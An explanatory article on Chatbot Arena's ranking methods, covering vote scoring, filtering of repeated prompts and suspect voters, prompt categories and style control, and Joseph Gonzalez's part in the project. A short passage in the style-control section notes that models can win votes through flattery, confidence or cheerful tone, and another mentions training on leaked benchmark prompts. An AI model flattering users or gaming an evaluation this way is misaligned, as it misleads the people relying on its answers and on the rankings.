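# Joseph Gonzalez and Chatbot Arena's Changes of Method: Vote Filtering, Category Leaderboards and Style Control

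## How the Arena turns votes into a ranking, and Gonzalez's part in it

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site's operators combine millions of these votes into a ranking that AI companies cite widely. They first called the site LMSYS Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and since early 2026 just Arena. Joseph Gonzalez, a professor of computer science at UC Berkeley, helped start the site in 2023 and co-wrote the papers behind it.

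Since 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators have made several changes to the basic procedure for turning votes into a ranking. They have thinned out repeated questions, dropped suspect voters, published separate rankings for coding and other kinds of question, and adjusted scores for the length and formatting of answers.

### A battle

The Arena calls a single comparison a battle. The visitor can write any prompt. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who set out the method in *Chatbot Arena*, offer no preset prompts because they want the variety of real use. The site chooses two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue talking to both before voting with one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the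 vote. A keyword filter removes conversations that mention a model's or company's name, since a voter who knows the name may be judging by reputation.

The Arena asks voters to compare two answers instead of marking each out of ten because tens of thousands of strangers will not share a grading scale, but each can say which answer is better.

In *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched the site on 3 May 2023, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) explained why they used public votes rather than a test with an answer key. They argued that people ask chatbots open-ended questions and that it is very hard to write a program that grades the replies. They also wanted a system that could handle many models without comparing every pair, rank a new model after relatively few trials, and produce a single order. Chiang and colleagues were also worried about contamination, because the questions in a fixed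 test can leak into the text on which companies train their models, and a model may then do well because it has seen the answers. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site, gave the same reason in its policy, saying that fresh prompts from real people are harder to train on in advance.

Live voting has its own drawbacks. Battles are judged only by the voter's opinion, without the answer key a fixed test has. The voters are also self-selected. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, with 77% of conversations in English. Chiang and colleagues expected most of those users to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. The prompts they type into a chat window may be very different from those a hospital or bank would send.

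### From votes to scores

The first table used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls according to how far the result differed from the expected one. The table was based on 4,700 votes on nine models, and LMSYS's own Vicuna-13b ranked first with a rating of 1169.

Elo gives recent games more weight than old ones. That suits a chess player who is improving, but most language models don't change after release. The ratings were also unstable. LMSYS's December 2023 update, *Chatbot Arena*, describes the team's temporary fix, which was to shuffle the votes into 1,000 different orders and sample the resulting scores. This steadied the ratings but gave error ranges that were too wide. The team therefore moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order.

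The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, gives each competitor one number, its strength. Suppose models X and Y have strengths x and y. Then

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(y − x))

Two models of equal strength each have a probability of one half of beating the other. The probability depends only on the difference between their strengths, so adding 5 to every strength leaves it unchanged. The analyst therefore fixes one model's strength at zero and measures the others relative to it.

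To find the strengths from the votes, the operators run a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, lay out the data as a large table with a row for each battle and a column for each model. The model on the left of the screen gets +1, the model on the right gets −1, and every other model gets 0. Three battles among models X, Y and Z would look like this:

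| Battle | X | Y | Z | Left model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (left) against Y (right), X wins | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z (left) against X (right), X wins | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Y (left) against Z (right), Y wins | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |

Fitting the regression means choosing the strengths that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

The fitted strengths are small decimals. Multiplying them by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adding a constant puts them on the chess scale, and the result is the Arena Score. On that scale a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a gap of 100 points the sum is

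P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.562) ≈ 0.64

so the higher model should win about 64 battles in 100. With ties counted as halves, 50 wins, 28 ties and 22 losses come to the same thing. A 200-point gap gives 76%, and a 10-point gap only a little over 51%.

Real gaps in score can look larger than they are. When LMSYS separated two versions of GPT-4 in December 2023, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which the team called a significant difference. By the formula, the March version would win about 57 of 100 battles against the June version. LMSYS could not say what had caused the gap. Voters may have preferred the older version, but the mix of users could also have changed over the summer, and the March version had never faced the models that arrived after July.

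Giving each model a single number for its strength makes it possible to rank two models that were never compared directly, through the opponents they share. If X stands 100 points above Y, and Y 100 above Z, the formula predicts that X will beat Z 76% of the time. This assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's strength. Z might be good at exactly the things X does badly, which a single number can't represent. Chiang and colleagues accept that the formula may not hold exactly, and they use error estimates that stay valid when it fails. The strengths also don't show why voters preferred one answer to another.

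The operators can easily extend the regression by adding columns for things other than models. In March 2026 the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and on 12 May it began counting those votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The votes showed two new biases: voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. The operators added a column for each bias so that the regression would estimate those effects separately from the models' strengths. The adjustment for length and formatting works in the same way.

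### From scores to ranks

A score is an estimate, and another batch of voters would have produced a slightly different one. The Arena therefore gives each score a confidence interval, a range that reflects this uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.

In an invented example, model P scores 1300 (with an interval from 1290 to 1310), Q scores 1292 (1284 to 1300), and R scores 1280 (1275 to 1285). P and Q both rank first because their intervals overlap. R's interval lies entirely below P's but slightly overlaps Q's, so only P is clearly ahead of R, and R ranks second despite having the third-best score. Chiang and colleagues point out that, with high probability, the rule gives no model a worse rank than it deserves, though it may rank some too high.

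Wider intervals produce more ties, and this happened on 23 July 2025. Until then, according to the changelog, the operators had calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which meant repeatedly resampling the recorded votes, refitting the scores each time and measuring the spread. They replaced this with a closed-form equation based on the central limit theorem, which needs only one calculation. The two methods gave nearly the same intervals. Chiang and colleagues had written in 2024 that they had already chosen a formula of this kind for the site, but the site seems to have adopted it more than a year later.

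The widening came from a second change on the same day, a new weighting of battles. New models have few votes, and retired ones can gather no more. The operators now weight each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pairing appears. If one pairing has 100 battles and another has 10,000, each battle in the rarer pairing counts a hundred times as much. The 2024 paper had also used inverse weights, for a related reason. The site deliberately shows some pairs more often than others because close matches are more informative, and an unweighted fit would be skewed towards those pairs.

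The drawback is more noise, because chance variation in a few heavily weighted votes has a large effect on the ranking. The operators warned of wider intervals and more shared ranks, especially where models had few votes, as in the separate ranking for questions about images. This looks like a fair trade because, although the table now separates fewer models, their order depends less on which ones happened to get the most traffic.

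### What Gonzalez did and did not write

Gonzalez signed the founding post of May 2023 and is the tenth of eleven authors on the 2024 Chatbot Arena paper. He is also the seventh of eight on the Arena-Hard paper by Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, which supplied the criteria the Arena uses to identify difficult prompts. Computer scientists usually put supervising faculty near the end of an author list, and an undated speaker biography from AI Council, *Joseph Gonzalez*, describes him as leading the LMSYS project. He also co-signed one of LMSYS's analyses of its own votes, *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), which examined why voters liked a new model from Meta so much.

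Gonzalez is not credited on the posts that announced the Arena's best-known changes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang wrote the one on style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) presented the ranking for difficult prompts in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*. Gonzalez is also not among the eight contributors to the overview *Chatbot Arena Categories* (Li, Chiang and colleagues) or the four who wrote a later post on emotional tone, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues).

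The style post on the LMSYS site was written by its three signatories, so readers have to look elsewhere for Gonzalez's own views on style. Readers may still credit him because the post ends with a citation to the 2024 paper that includes his name, and because the podcaster Krohn (2023), in *Vicuña, Gorilla, Chatbot Arena and Socially Beneficial LLMs, with Prof. Joey Gonzalez*, introduced him as the man behind the Arena.

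The project has since left the university. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), LMSYS began in 2023 as a collaboration between Berkeley and four other universities, and researchers at Berkeley's SkyLab later ran the site separately as LMArena. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in April 2025 the team announced a company, which LMArena said would pay for improvements and could sell evaluations to AI developers.

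Gonzalez does not appear to hold a post in that company. Contrary Research names three founders: Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica. *Arena*, a page by Lightspeed, an Arena investor, lists the same three as the company's leaders. Gonzalez's own biography lists him as co-founder and head of AI at another company, RunLLM, and mentions no job at Arena. He could still own shares in Arena or advise it informally.

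### The trouble with GPT-4o-mini

In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini, a small model that cost 15 cents per million input tokens (word fragments), compared with three dollars for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did remarkably well on the Arena, and many users did not believe the result. The team opened its post on style control that August with this complaint: "Why is GPT-4o-mini so good? Why does Claude rank so low"?

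LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), as first published, lists GPT-4o-mini as tied for sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet before any adjustment. GPT-4o-mini ranked well above two large and expensive models, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo in eleventh place and Claude 3 Opus in sixteenth. The software engineer and blogger Goedecke later recalled that people widely considered the Claude Sonnet line the best available for most of 2024, but that it struggled on the leaderboard.

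The users' evidence was mostly anecdotal, as the team itself said. The tie for sixth place may also mean little, since five models shared that rank and their intervals were bound to be close. But Claude 3 Opus ranked sixteenth, which under the Arena's rule means that fifteen models were clearly ahead of it, so chance is a poor explanation for the ten places between it and GPT-4o-mini. Easy questions explain these rankings only in part, at most. On difficult prompts alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved ahead of GPT-4o-mini to second place, but GPT-4o-mini was still fourth and Opus fourteenth.

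## Deciding which votes and prompts count

Before calculating any scores, the Arena's operators discard some votes and sort the rest by kind of prompt. Either step can change a model's rank even if the votes cast stay the same.

### Repeated prompts

Many first-time visitors type "hello". Almost any chatbot can return a greeting, so a vote on two greetings is weak evidence of which model is better, yet it counts as much as a vote on two attempts to fix a program. In May 2024 Li and colleagues introduced de-duplication to limit the effect of such votes. They took the most common 0.1% of prompts, about 1,000 prompts that were mostly greetings in different languages, and kept at most 25 occurrences of each, which removed 8.6% of all votes.

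In July 2025 Arena replaced this with a version that uses hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and identical texts have identical hashes, so a program can count repeats quickly. The new version treats the most common 0.5% of prompts as repeats, keeps a limited number of each, and discards about 10% of all votes. Arena now restricts a much larger share of prompts but loses only slightly more votes, probably because a few greetings account for most of the repetition.

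A hash will normally miss a reworded question. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* used a looser measure on 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. The analysts converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity was 0.7 or higher. They chose 0.7 by reading examples and judging how similar two prompts had to be to count as the same question. By this measure, about 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate from any earlier day.

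Variations on "hi" made up 2.1% of the prompts. Other repeated prompts were favourite puzzles, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", which users use to test a new model. The share of fresh prompts dropped in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. Many users also typed the same prompt several times in a day to see how different pairs of models handled it.

A 75% share of fresh prompts gives good but incomplete protection against contamination. A company that trained a model on old Arena prompts could still expect about a quarter of new prompts to be similar to them. Memorising widely used benchmarks would help very little, because fewer than 1% of the prompts appear in them.

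Removing duplicate prompts may not change scores much. In its 2024 analysis of Llama 3, LMSYS found that about 9% of the prompts in battles between Llama 3-70B and five leading models were duplicates. Removing them changed Llama 3's win rate against each opponent by at most 1.4 percentage points, and the largest change came from the smallest sample, 349 battles. Llama 3's high rank did not depend on repeated prompts, though the analysis covered only one model over a few weeks.

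### Revealed names and follow-up votes

The July 2025 update also strengthened the filter that protects models' anonymity. The older filter searched for keywords, while the new one uses a language model to find conversations in which the user tries to get a model to reveal its name, for example by asking "What is your name?" Arena drops those conversations and any associated with them. The filter flags less than 4% of votes.

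The operators later made two smaller corrections. In September 2025 Google's image generator, nicknamed nano-banana, attracted many visitors who wanted pictures, and some of them asked models that could not produce any. The operators removed those battles from the text and vision rankings. In October they removed the rare battles in which a model had faced itself.

The operators also had to decide whether to count follow-up votes, and they count them all. Since May 2025, users have been able to vote, learn the models' names and continue the conversation with a new pair of models, which receives the previous winning answer as context. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, reports that these follow-up votes made up about 30% of the total. Including them lowered the scores of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini scores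 fell less when the previous answer had come from another Gemini model, so a follow-up vote partly measures how well a model continues from another model's answer.

### Suspect voters

A person who votes without reading the answers is harder to identify than a repeated greeting, because any single vote could be sincere. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues proposed a test that identifies users by IP address and compares each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models.

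For each new vote, the test calculates a p-value, which is small when the vote is unusual:

p = (1 + past votes at least as favourable to the second model) / (1 + all past votes on the pair)

Suppose X and Y have met 99 times and Y, listed second, has won 19. A new vote for Y gives p = (1 + 19) / (1 + 99) = 0.2. The vote is only mildly unusual, since about one voter in five would make the same choice.

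The next step is to combine the p-values from many votes by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised:

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

For an ordinary voter, M roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, so its cut-offs can be looked up in standard tables. Ten votes at p = 0.2 are each unremarkable, but together they give M = −2 × 10 × ln 0.2 = 32.2. This is suspicious because it exceeds the 5% cut-off for ten votes, 31.4, and an ordinary voter would reach such a total less than one time in twenty.

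The real test is a little stricter because it checks each user up to five times. The checks come at random points in the first 100 votes, so that a user can't time bad behaviour to avoid them. Because each check could raise a false alarm, Chiang and colleagues divide the permitted false-alarm rate, α, by five. They tried α = 0.1 and α = 0.3, which give cut-offs of about 35.0 and 30.6 for ten votes. The voter in the example would pass at α = 0.1 but fail at α = 0.3.

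To test this, Chiang and colleagues picked by hand 25 anomalous users, who had typed "hi" 100 times or entered gibberish, and 25 normal users, who had each cast at least 50 votes.

| Setting | Anomalous users caught | Anomalous users missed | Normal users flagged | Normal users cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 24 |
| α = 0.3 | 21 | 4 | 8 | 17 |

They summarised the result as a 90% true positive rate. The figure matches the share of flagged users who really were anomalous (13 out of 14), though the term usually means the share of anomalous users that a test catches. At that setting the test missed nearly half of the anomalous users. The looser setting caught 21 of the 25 but also flagged about a third of the normal users. The anomalous users the test missed had mostly behaved badly only some of the time.

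Half of the users in this trial were anomalous, but the real share is presumably much lower, so most of the users flagged in practice could well be normal. If the real share were 5%, then among 1,000 users the stricter setting would catch 26 of the 50 anomalous ones and also flag about 38 of the 950 normal ones. These numbers are very rough because the trial had only 25 normal users.

The published formula also has trouble detecting people who vote at random. In the example, a vote for X gives p = 1 and adds nothing to M, while a vote for Y adds 3.2. Someone who tossed a coin would therefore add an average of 1.6 per vote. The cut-off rises by more than 2 per vote, so M would almost never reach it.

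Most users also vote too rarely for the test to reveal much about them. LMSYS counted 316,372 voters by spring 2024. The median voter had voted once, and the most active had voted 591 times. A person who votes once has a one-in-twenty chance of being checked. Rare voters can do little damage individually, and frequent voters do not seem to have distorted the ranking in the case LMSYS examined. When the team gave every voter equal weight, Llama 3-70B's win rate moved from 54.1% to 54.3%.

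In September 2025 Arena announced a filter that removes votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns. The filter is meant to exclude people who vote arbitrarily, but if it works as the 2024 paper describes, it will miss many of them.

Random votes that filtering misses could move some models several places in the ranking. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took 55,000 public Arena votes, assigned random results to 10% of them and recalculated the ranking. Of the three models they followed, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the battles, so models with far more votes would probably move less. Nobody knows what share of real votes is random.

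Zhao and colleagues also doubt that any filter can separate careless votes from honest disagreement, since two attentive people may prefer different answers for good reasons. They suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, because people agree more about models than about single answers. That could work for frequent voters, but not for people who have voted only once, because one vote isn't enough to produce a ranking.

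Deliberate manipulation is another risk. In a simulation, Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that about a thousand hostile votes could change the ranking if the site had no bot protection or other defences (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, 2025).

In January 2026 the operators rebuilt their data pipeline to apply the filters more consistently across all votes, and they extended de-duplication to the image and video rankings. Scores changed little except where there were few votes. Outsiders can check some of this work. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company has logged every change of method since July 2025 and publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes.

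### Hard prompts

Even without the greetings, the Arena has many prompts that any decent model can answer. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. If most prompts are like the film requests, the two models will look closer than they would to a programmer.

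Gonzalez was one of seven authors of LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the April 2024 post that proposed a way to find the more demanding prompts. It lists seven criteria:

- Specificity: the prompt asks for a specific output.
- Domain knowledge: it covers one or more particular fields.
- Complexity: it has several levels of reasoning, components or variables.
- Problem-solving: the model has to work something out.
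- Creativity: the task calls for some invention.
- Technical accuracy: the answer has to be technically correct.
- Real-world application: the prompt relates to practical use.

A prompt scores one point for each criterion it meets. The team took 50 prompts at each score and again had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4's lead grew with the score. A GPT-4 judge may favour GPT-4, but the gap between larger and smaller models from Anthropic and Mistral also widened.

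In May 2024 Li and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3-70B to check over a million Arena prompts against the seven criteria. About 20% met at least six and became the Hard Prompts category. The model labelled only the prompts, and users' votes still determined the ranking. Among the published examples, "hello" meets none of the criteria and "what is cake" meets one. A request for a hydroponic nutrient recipe with precise amounts meets six, and a request for a Python script whose lines rhyme in pairs meets all seven.

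The threshold favours technical work. A hard prompt can fail at most one criterion, and most requests for fiction fail two because they need neither problem-solving nor technical accuracy. One prompt asks for the opening of a story about a man transported to the 1930s with his iPhone. It scores three, although such an opening is not easy to write well. Labels near the threshold are also debatable. Llama-3-70B labelled a textbook integral as having a real-world application, and without that point the integral would have missed the category.

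The small model Llama-3-8B was level with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the English ranking but fell well behind it on hard English prompts. Claude 3 Opus also overtook Llama-3-70B on the hard prompts. LMSYS had seen the same pattern a few weeks earlier in 1,000 battles between Llama-3-70B and the top three models. Llama-3-70B's win rate fell from the high 50s to the low 40s as prompts met more of the criteria for a hard prompt. It did best on open-ended creative requests, winning about 60% of the time.

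### Checking the labels

The Arena also has category leaderboards for mathematics, coding, instruction-following, creative writing, long prompts and many languages. Some categories use simple rules. The long-query category includes prompts of more than 500 tokens, and the operators identify coding prompts by searching for blocks of code and the names of programming languages. In October 2025 they corrected the coding rule to exclude prompts that only looked like code, such as text with Markdown, and applied the change to old votes too.

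Deciding whether a prompt counts as creative writing takes judgement, so Li and colleagues have a language model apply a checklist. A thank-you email does not count, but a humorously sarcastic one does. They test a labeller on 2,000 to 5,000 battles that one or more stronger models have labelled, sometimes with a manual check. They revise the instructions until the labeller agrees well enough with those labels, then run it on all the prompts.

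For creative writing, they compared Llama-3.1-70B with GPT-4o-mini, which reasoned step by step before answering. Llama's accuracy was 96.1% and its recall, the share of creative prompts it found, was 96.6%, but its precision, the share of its selections that were creative, was 66.7%.

At these rates, about 75 of every 1,000 prompts are creative. The labeller finds 73 of them and wrongly adds 36 others, so a third of the prompts in the category do not belong there. Its high accuracy is misleading because few prompts are creative, and a labeller that rejected every prompt would still be right about 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's labels could also be wrong.

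In 2025 LMArena replaced Llama-3-70B with DeepSeek-V3 as the model that assigns prompts to categories. It compared both models' labels with those from four large models, counting a prompt as part of a category if at least two of the four put it there.

| Category | Precision: Llama-3-70B | Precision: DeepSeek-V3 | Recall: Llama-3-70B | Recall: DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 57% | 89% | 89% | 70% |
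| Hard prompts | 77% | 79% | 49% | 60% |
| Mathematics | 80% | 83% | 90% | 90% |
| Creative writing | 84% | 88% | 82% | 86% |

The new labeller was better on most measures, but it also changed what some categories contained. For every 100 prompts that the reference labels placed under instruction-following, the old labeller selected about 157 and the new one about 79. The switch would therefore shrink the category by about half even if users typed the same prompts, and LMArena attributes most of the category's decline to it.

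The Hard Prompts category grew over the same period, to 37% of new prompts. LMArena does not attribute this growth to the new labeller, but the figures in the table imply that switching labellers would by itself enlarge the category by about a fifth. Some of the growth is probably real, because the share had been rising since 2023 under the old labeller, with peaks during the school year. The new labeller still missed 40% of the prompts with a reference label of hard.

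### Expert prompts

By late 2025 the Hard Prompts category held about a third of all prompts, and the operators wanted a more selective set. In November they introduced Arena Expert, which selects only 5.5% of prompts, based on depth of reasoning and specificity. They also launched eight leaderboards for occupational fields, including law and government, medicine, and software.

The stricter definition separates some models that score about the same on general prompts. In data from 1 December 2025, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 1460 on general prompts and 1545 on expert prompts, while Grok 4.1 scores 1465 and 1440. By the Arena's formula, Claude's expected share of wins against Grok rises from 49% to 65%. Models that reason at length before answering gain a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lose a median of 9.

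Li and colleagues compared the earlier category leaderboards and found that their rankings correlated highly, especially those for coding, mathematics and hard prompts. The choice of category matters more for models with uneven abilities, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, which did well on mathematics and poorly on creative writing.

The overall ranking also depends on the mix of prompts, which is still changing. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats turned into battles, and these come disproportionately from coding and from longer and harder prompts.

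The same voters still judge the answers to hard prompts. When LMSYS built a benchmark from difficult Arena prompts in 2024, its team wrote in a post that judging the answers required expertise and that hiring experts would be too slow and expensive, so they used a language model instead. On the Arena, whoever typed the prompt judges the answers. Someone who asks a difficult question about tax law may be a tax lawyer, or may be asking because they know nothing about it. If they can't check the answers, they may well choose the one that looks more thorough.

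## Adjusting scores for length and formatting

In August 2024 Li and colleagues introduced style control, which estimates how much an answer's length and its use of headers, bold text and lists sway voters, then removes that effect from the models' scores. They were responding to users who couldn't see why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high. Their post describes two imaginary models, one that is accurate but terse and another that is less reliable but writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers. A single score can't show that the first is better on substance and the second on style.

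### Measuring a difference in style

The first version of style control uses four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The last three come from Markdown, the plain-text marks that a chat window displays as formatting. For each feature, the operators compare the two answers in a battle with one number:

z = (left answer's count − right answer's count) / (left answer's count + right answer's count)

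Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the lengths measures the gap relative to the size of the answers. A difference of 20 tokens is small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but it makes an answer of 40 tokens twice as long as one of 20. The division gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for the long pair and 20/60, or about 0.33, for the short pair.

A pair of responses with 1,000 and 2,000 tokens also gives 0.33. The formula gives the same value whenever one response is twice as long as the other, which may not match how people read. Someone might prefer a 40-token response to a 20-token one, but a 1,000-token response to a 2,000-token one.

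Others scale the gap differently. AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark with its own length adjustment, divides the difference by its standard deviation across all comparisons, then compresses the result to between −1 and 1. On that scale, a gap of 20 tokens counts the same for short and long answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, adapts the Arena's method but uses plain differences in its main analysis, without dividing by the sum.

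The Arena's last step is to normalise each z, so that the effects of length and headers can be compared. LMSYS does not specify how it does this. The conversions into points below assume the usual method, which rescales each feature so that one unit equals one standard deviation, the typical size of a gap between two answers.

### The extended regression

The ordinary regression has one column for each model. Style control adds four more, one for each feature. If model X is on the left and Y on the right, the prediction becomes

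P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

s = x − y + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

Here x and y are the models' strengths, the z's are the four style differences, and the g's are the style coefficients. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together. When two answers match on all four features, the style terms are zero and the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry. An adjusted score therefore predicts how a model would do if its answers were as long and as heavily formatted as its opponent's.

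Each style coefficient gives the change in the logarithm of the odds of winning when that feature rises by one unit. LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

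In an even match, one standard deviation of extra length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)), or about 56%. That equals 0.249 × 174, or about 43 points, on the Arena's scale. One standard deviation of extra lists adds about five points, extra headers about four, and extra bold text about three.

Suppose model P beats model Q in 60% of battles, and P's answers are always one standard deviation longer. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. Length accounts for 43 of them, so P's adjusted lead is about 27 points, and P would win about 54% of battles if the answers were equally long.

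The regression can separate length from strength because answer lengths vary from prompt to prompt, so in a thousand battles between two models, each sometimes gives the longer answer. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, the regression attributes the difference to length. If each model's answers were always the same length, it would be hard to tell from the votes whether a wordy model won because of its length or its quality.

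The list coefficient is 0.031 when the regression includes length and 0.111 when it doesn't. Answers with many lists often win, but they also tend to be long, so without a column for length, the list coefficient mostly reflects the effect of length. The length coefficient hardly depends on formatting, rising only from 0.249 to 0.267 when the regression leaves out the formatting columns.

### How the ranking changed in 2024

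The adjustment moved several models a long way. These ranks date from August 2024, and the hard-prompt columns cover only the more demanding prompts:

| Model | Overall, unadjusted | Overall, adjusted | Hard prompts, unadjusted | Hard prompts, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
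| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini ranked below both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. This partly supports the users who had complained, because the two Claude models did better once voters' taste for length and formatting no longer counted. Style explains only part of the old ranking, since OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first on both lists. On hard prompts, it now shared first place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

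LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed at six and it gained only one place on hard prompts.

The results depend on which features go into the regression. Claude 3 Opus ranked 14th overall with an adjustment for length alone, 8th with one for formatting alone, and 10th with both. Opus probably used less formatting than its rivals, which would explain why it gained most from the formatting-only version, where the formatting coefficients are largest. GPT-4o-mini ranked 8th with the length adjustment alone and 11th with either of the others.

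### Length may stand in for quality

When the regression had no column for length, it attributed effects of length to lists. It can also attribute effects of quality to length, because it has no column for the quality of a single answer. Each model's strength accounts only for the average quality of its answers, and a model's longer answers may also be its better ones.

Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where a model that works through the problem step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. Voters may choose that answer because it is correct, but the regression uses only the fact that the longer answer won, which raises the length coefficient. A model that often shows its working then loses points for a habit that improves its answers. If half of the length coefficient came from better reasoning, the fair deduction for one standard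 deviation of extra length would be about 22 points, not 43.

The adjustment can also remove too little. A confident tone or a compliment to the user may win votes without adding length or formatting, so its effect stays in the model's score as if it reflected better content. A model could lose points for careful reasoning and keep points for flattery, and no one could tell from the votes alone which error was larger.

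Li and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their analysis was "still observational", meaning that they had studied answers as the models wrote them and had not varied the style themselves. In Latent Space's 2024 podcast *In the Arena*, Angelopoulos said that adding a length term removes the effect of length only under certain conditions, which analysts can't always verify. He called the method a good first step.

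Li and colleagues also said they were looking forward to running randomised trials on length, Markdown and other features. A formatting trial could be simple. The site could strip the headers and bold text from a random half of the copies of an answer and compare how often each version won. The wording would be identical, so a difference in votes would have to come from the formatting. Length is harder to test because shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

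Arena's changelog, which runs from July 2025 to October 2026, lists no such trial. The April 2025 post on emotional tone was also observational, and the 2026 corrections described below rely on regression too.

*RSI Arena* (2026) repeated the measurement by fitting the same four features to votes from two stages of its own experiment. The length coefficient was 0.169 in the first stage, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.370, and 0.394 in the second, with an interval from 0.242 to 0.559. Both intervals include Chatbot Arena's 0.249, although the first also includes zero. This is modest evidence that people elsewhere also prefer longer answers, but it can't show whether they like the length itself or the better content that may come with it.

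### Tone and emojis

By April 2025 many new models had become more cheerful, and Chen and colleagues added emotional tone and the number of emojis to the regression. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, read each conversation and give the chatbot's side one of five labels, from very negative to very positive. They told it to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, so a calm answer about a disaster should count as neutral.

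They fitted the new features twice, once alongside length and formatting and once alone:

| Feature | Coefficient with length and formatting included | Coefficient without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Number of emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

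Voters favoured warm answers over neutral ones even with length and formatting held fixed, so the 2024 version left some of the effect of style in the scores. Tone mattered much less than length, which had a coefficient of 0.2381 in the same regression, more than five times the size of the largest tone coefficient. Emojis made almost no difference once the regression accounted for tone. The advantage of a positive tone was smaller when the regression included length and formatting, probably because cheerful answers tended to be longer or more heavily formatted.

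The effect of tone looks larger in the raw win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. These figures do not account for which models wrote the answers, so part of the gap may exist because stronger models were also more cheerful. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest this comes from users who ask a chatbot to insult them ("Roast me") and prefer the one that does it properly.

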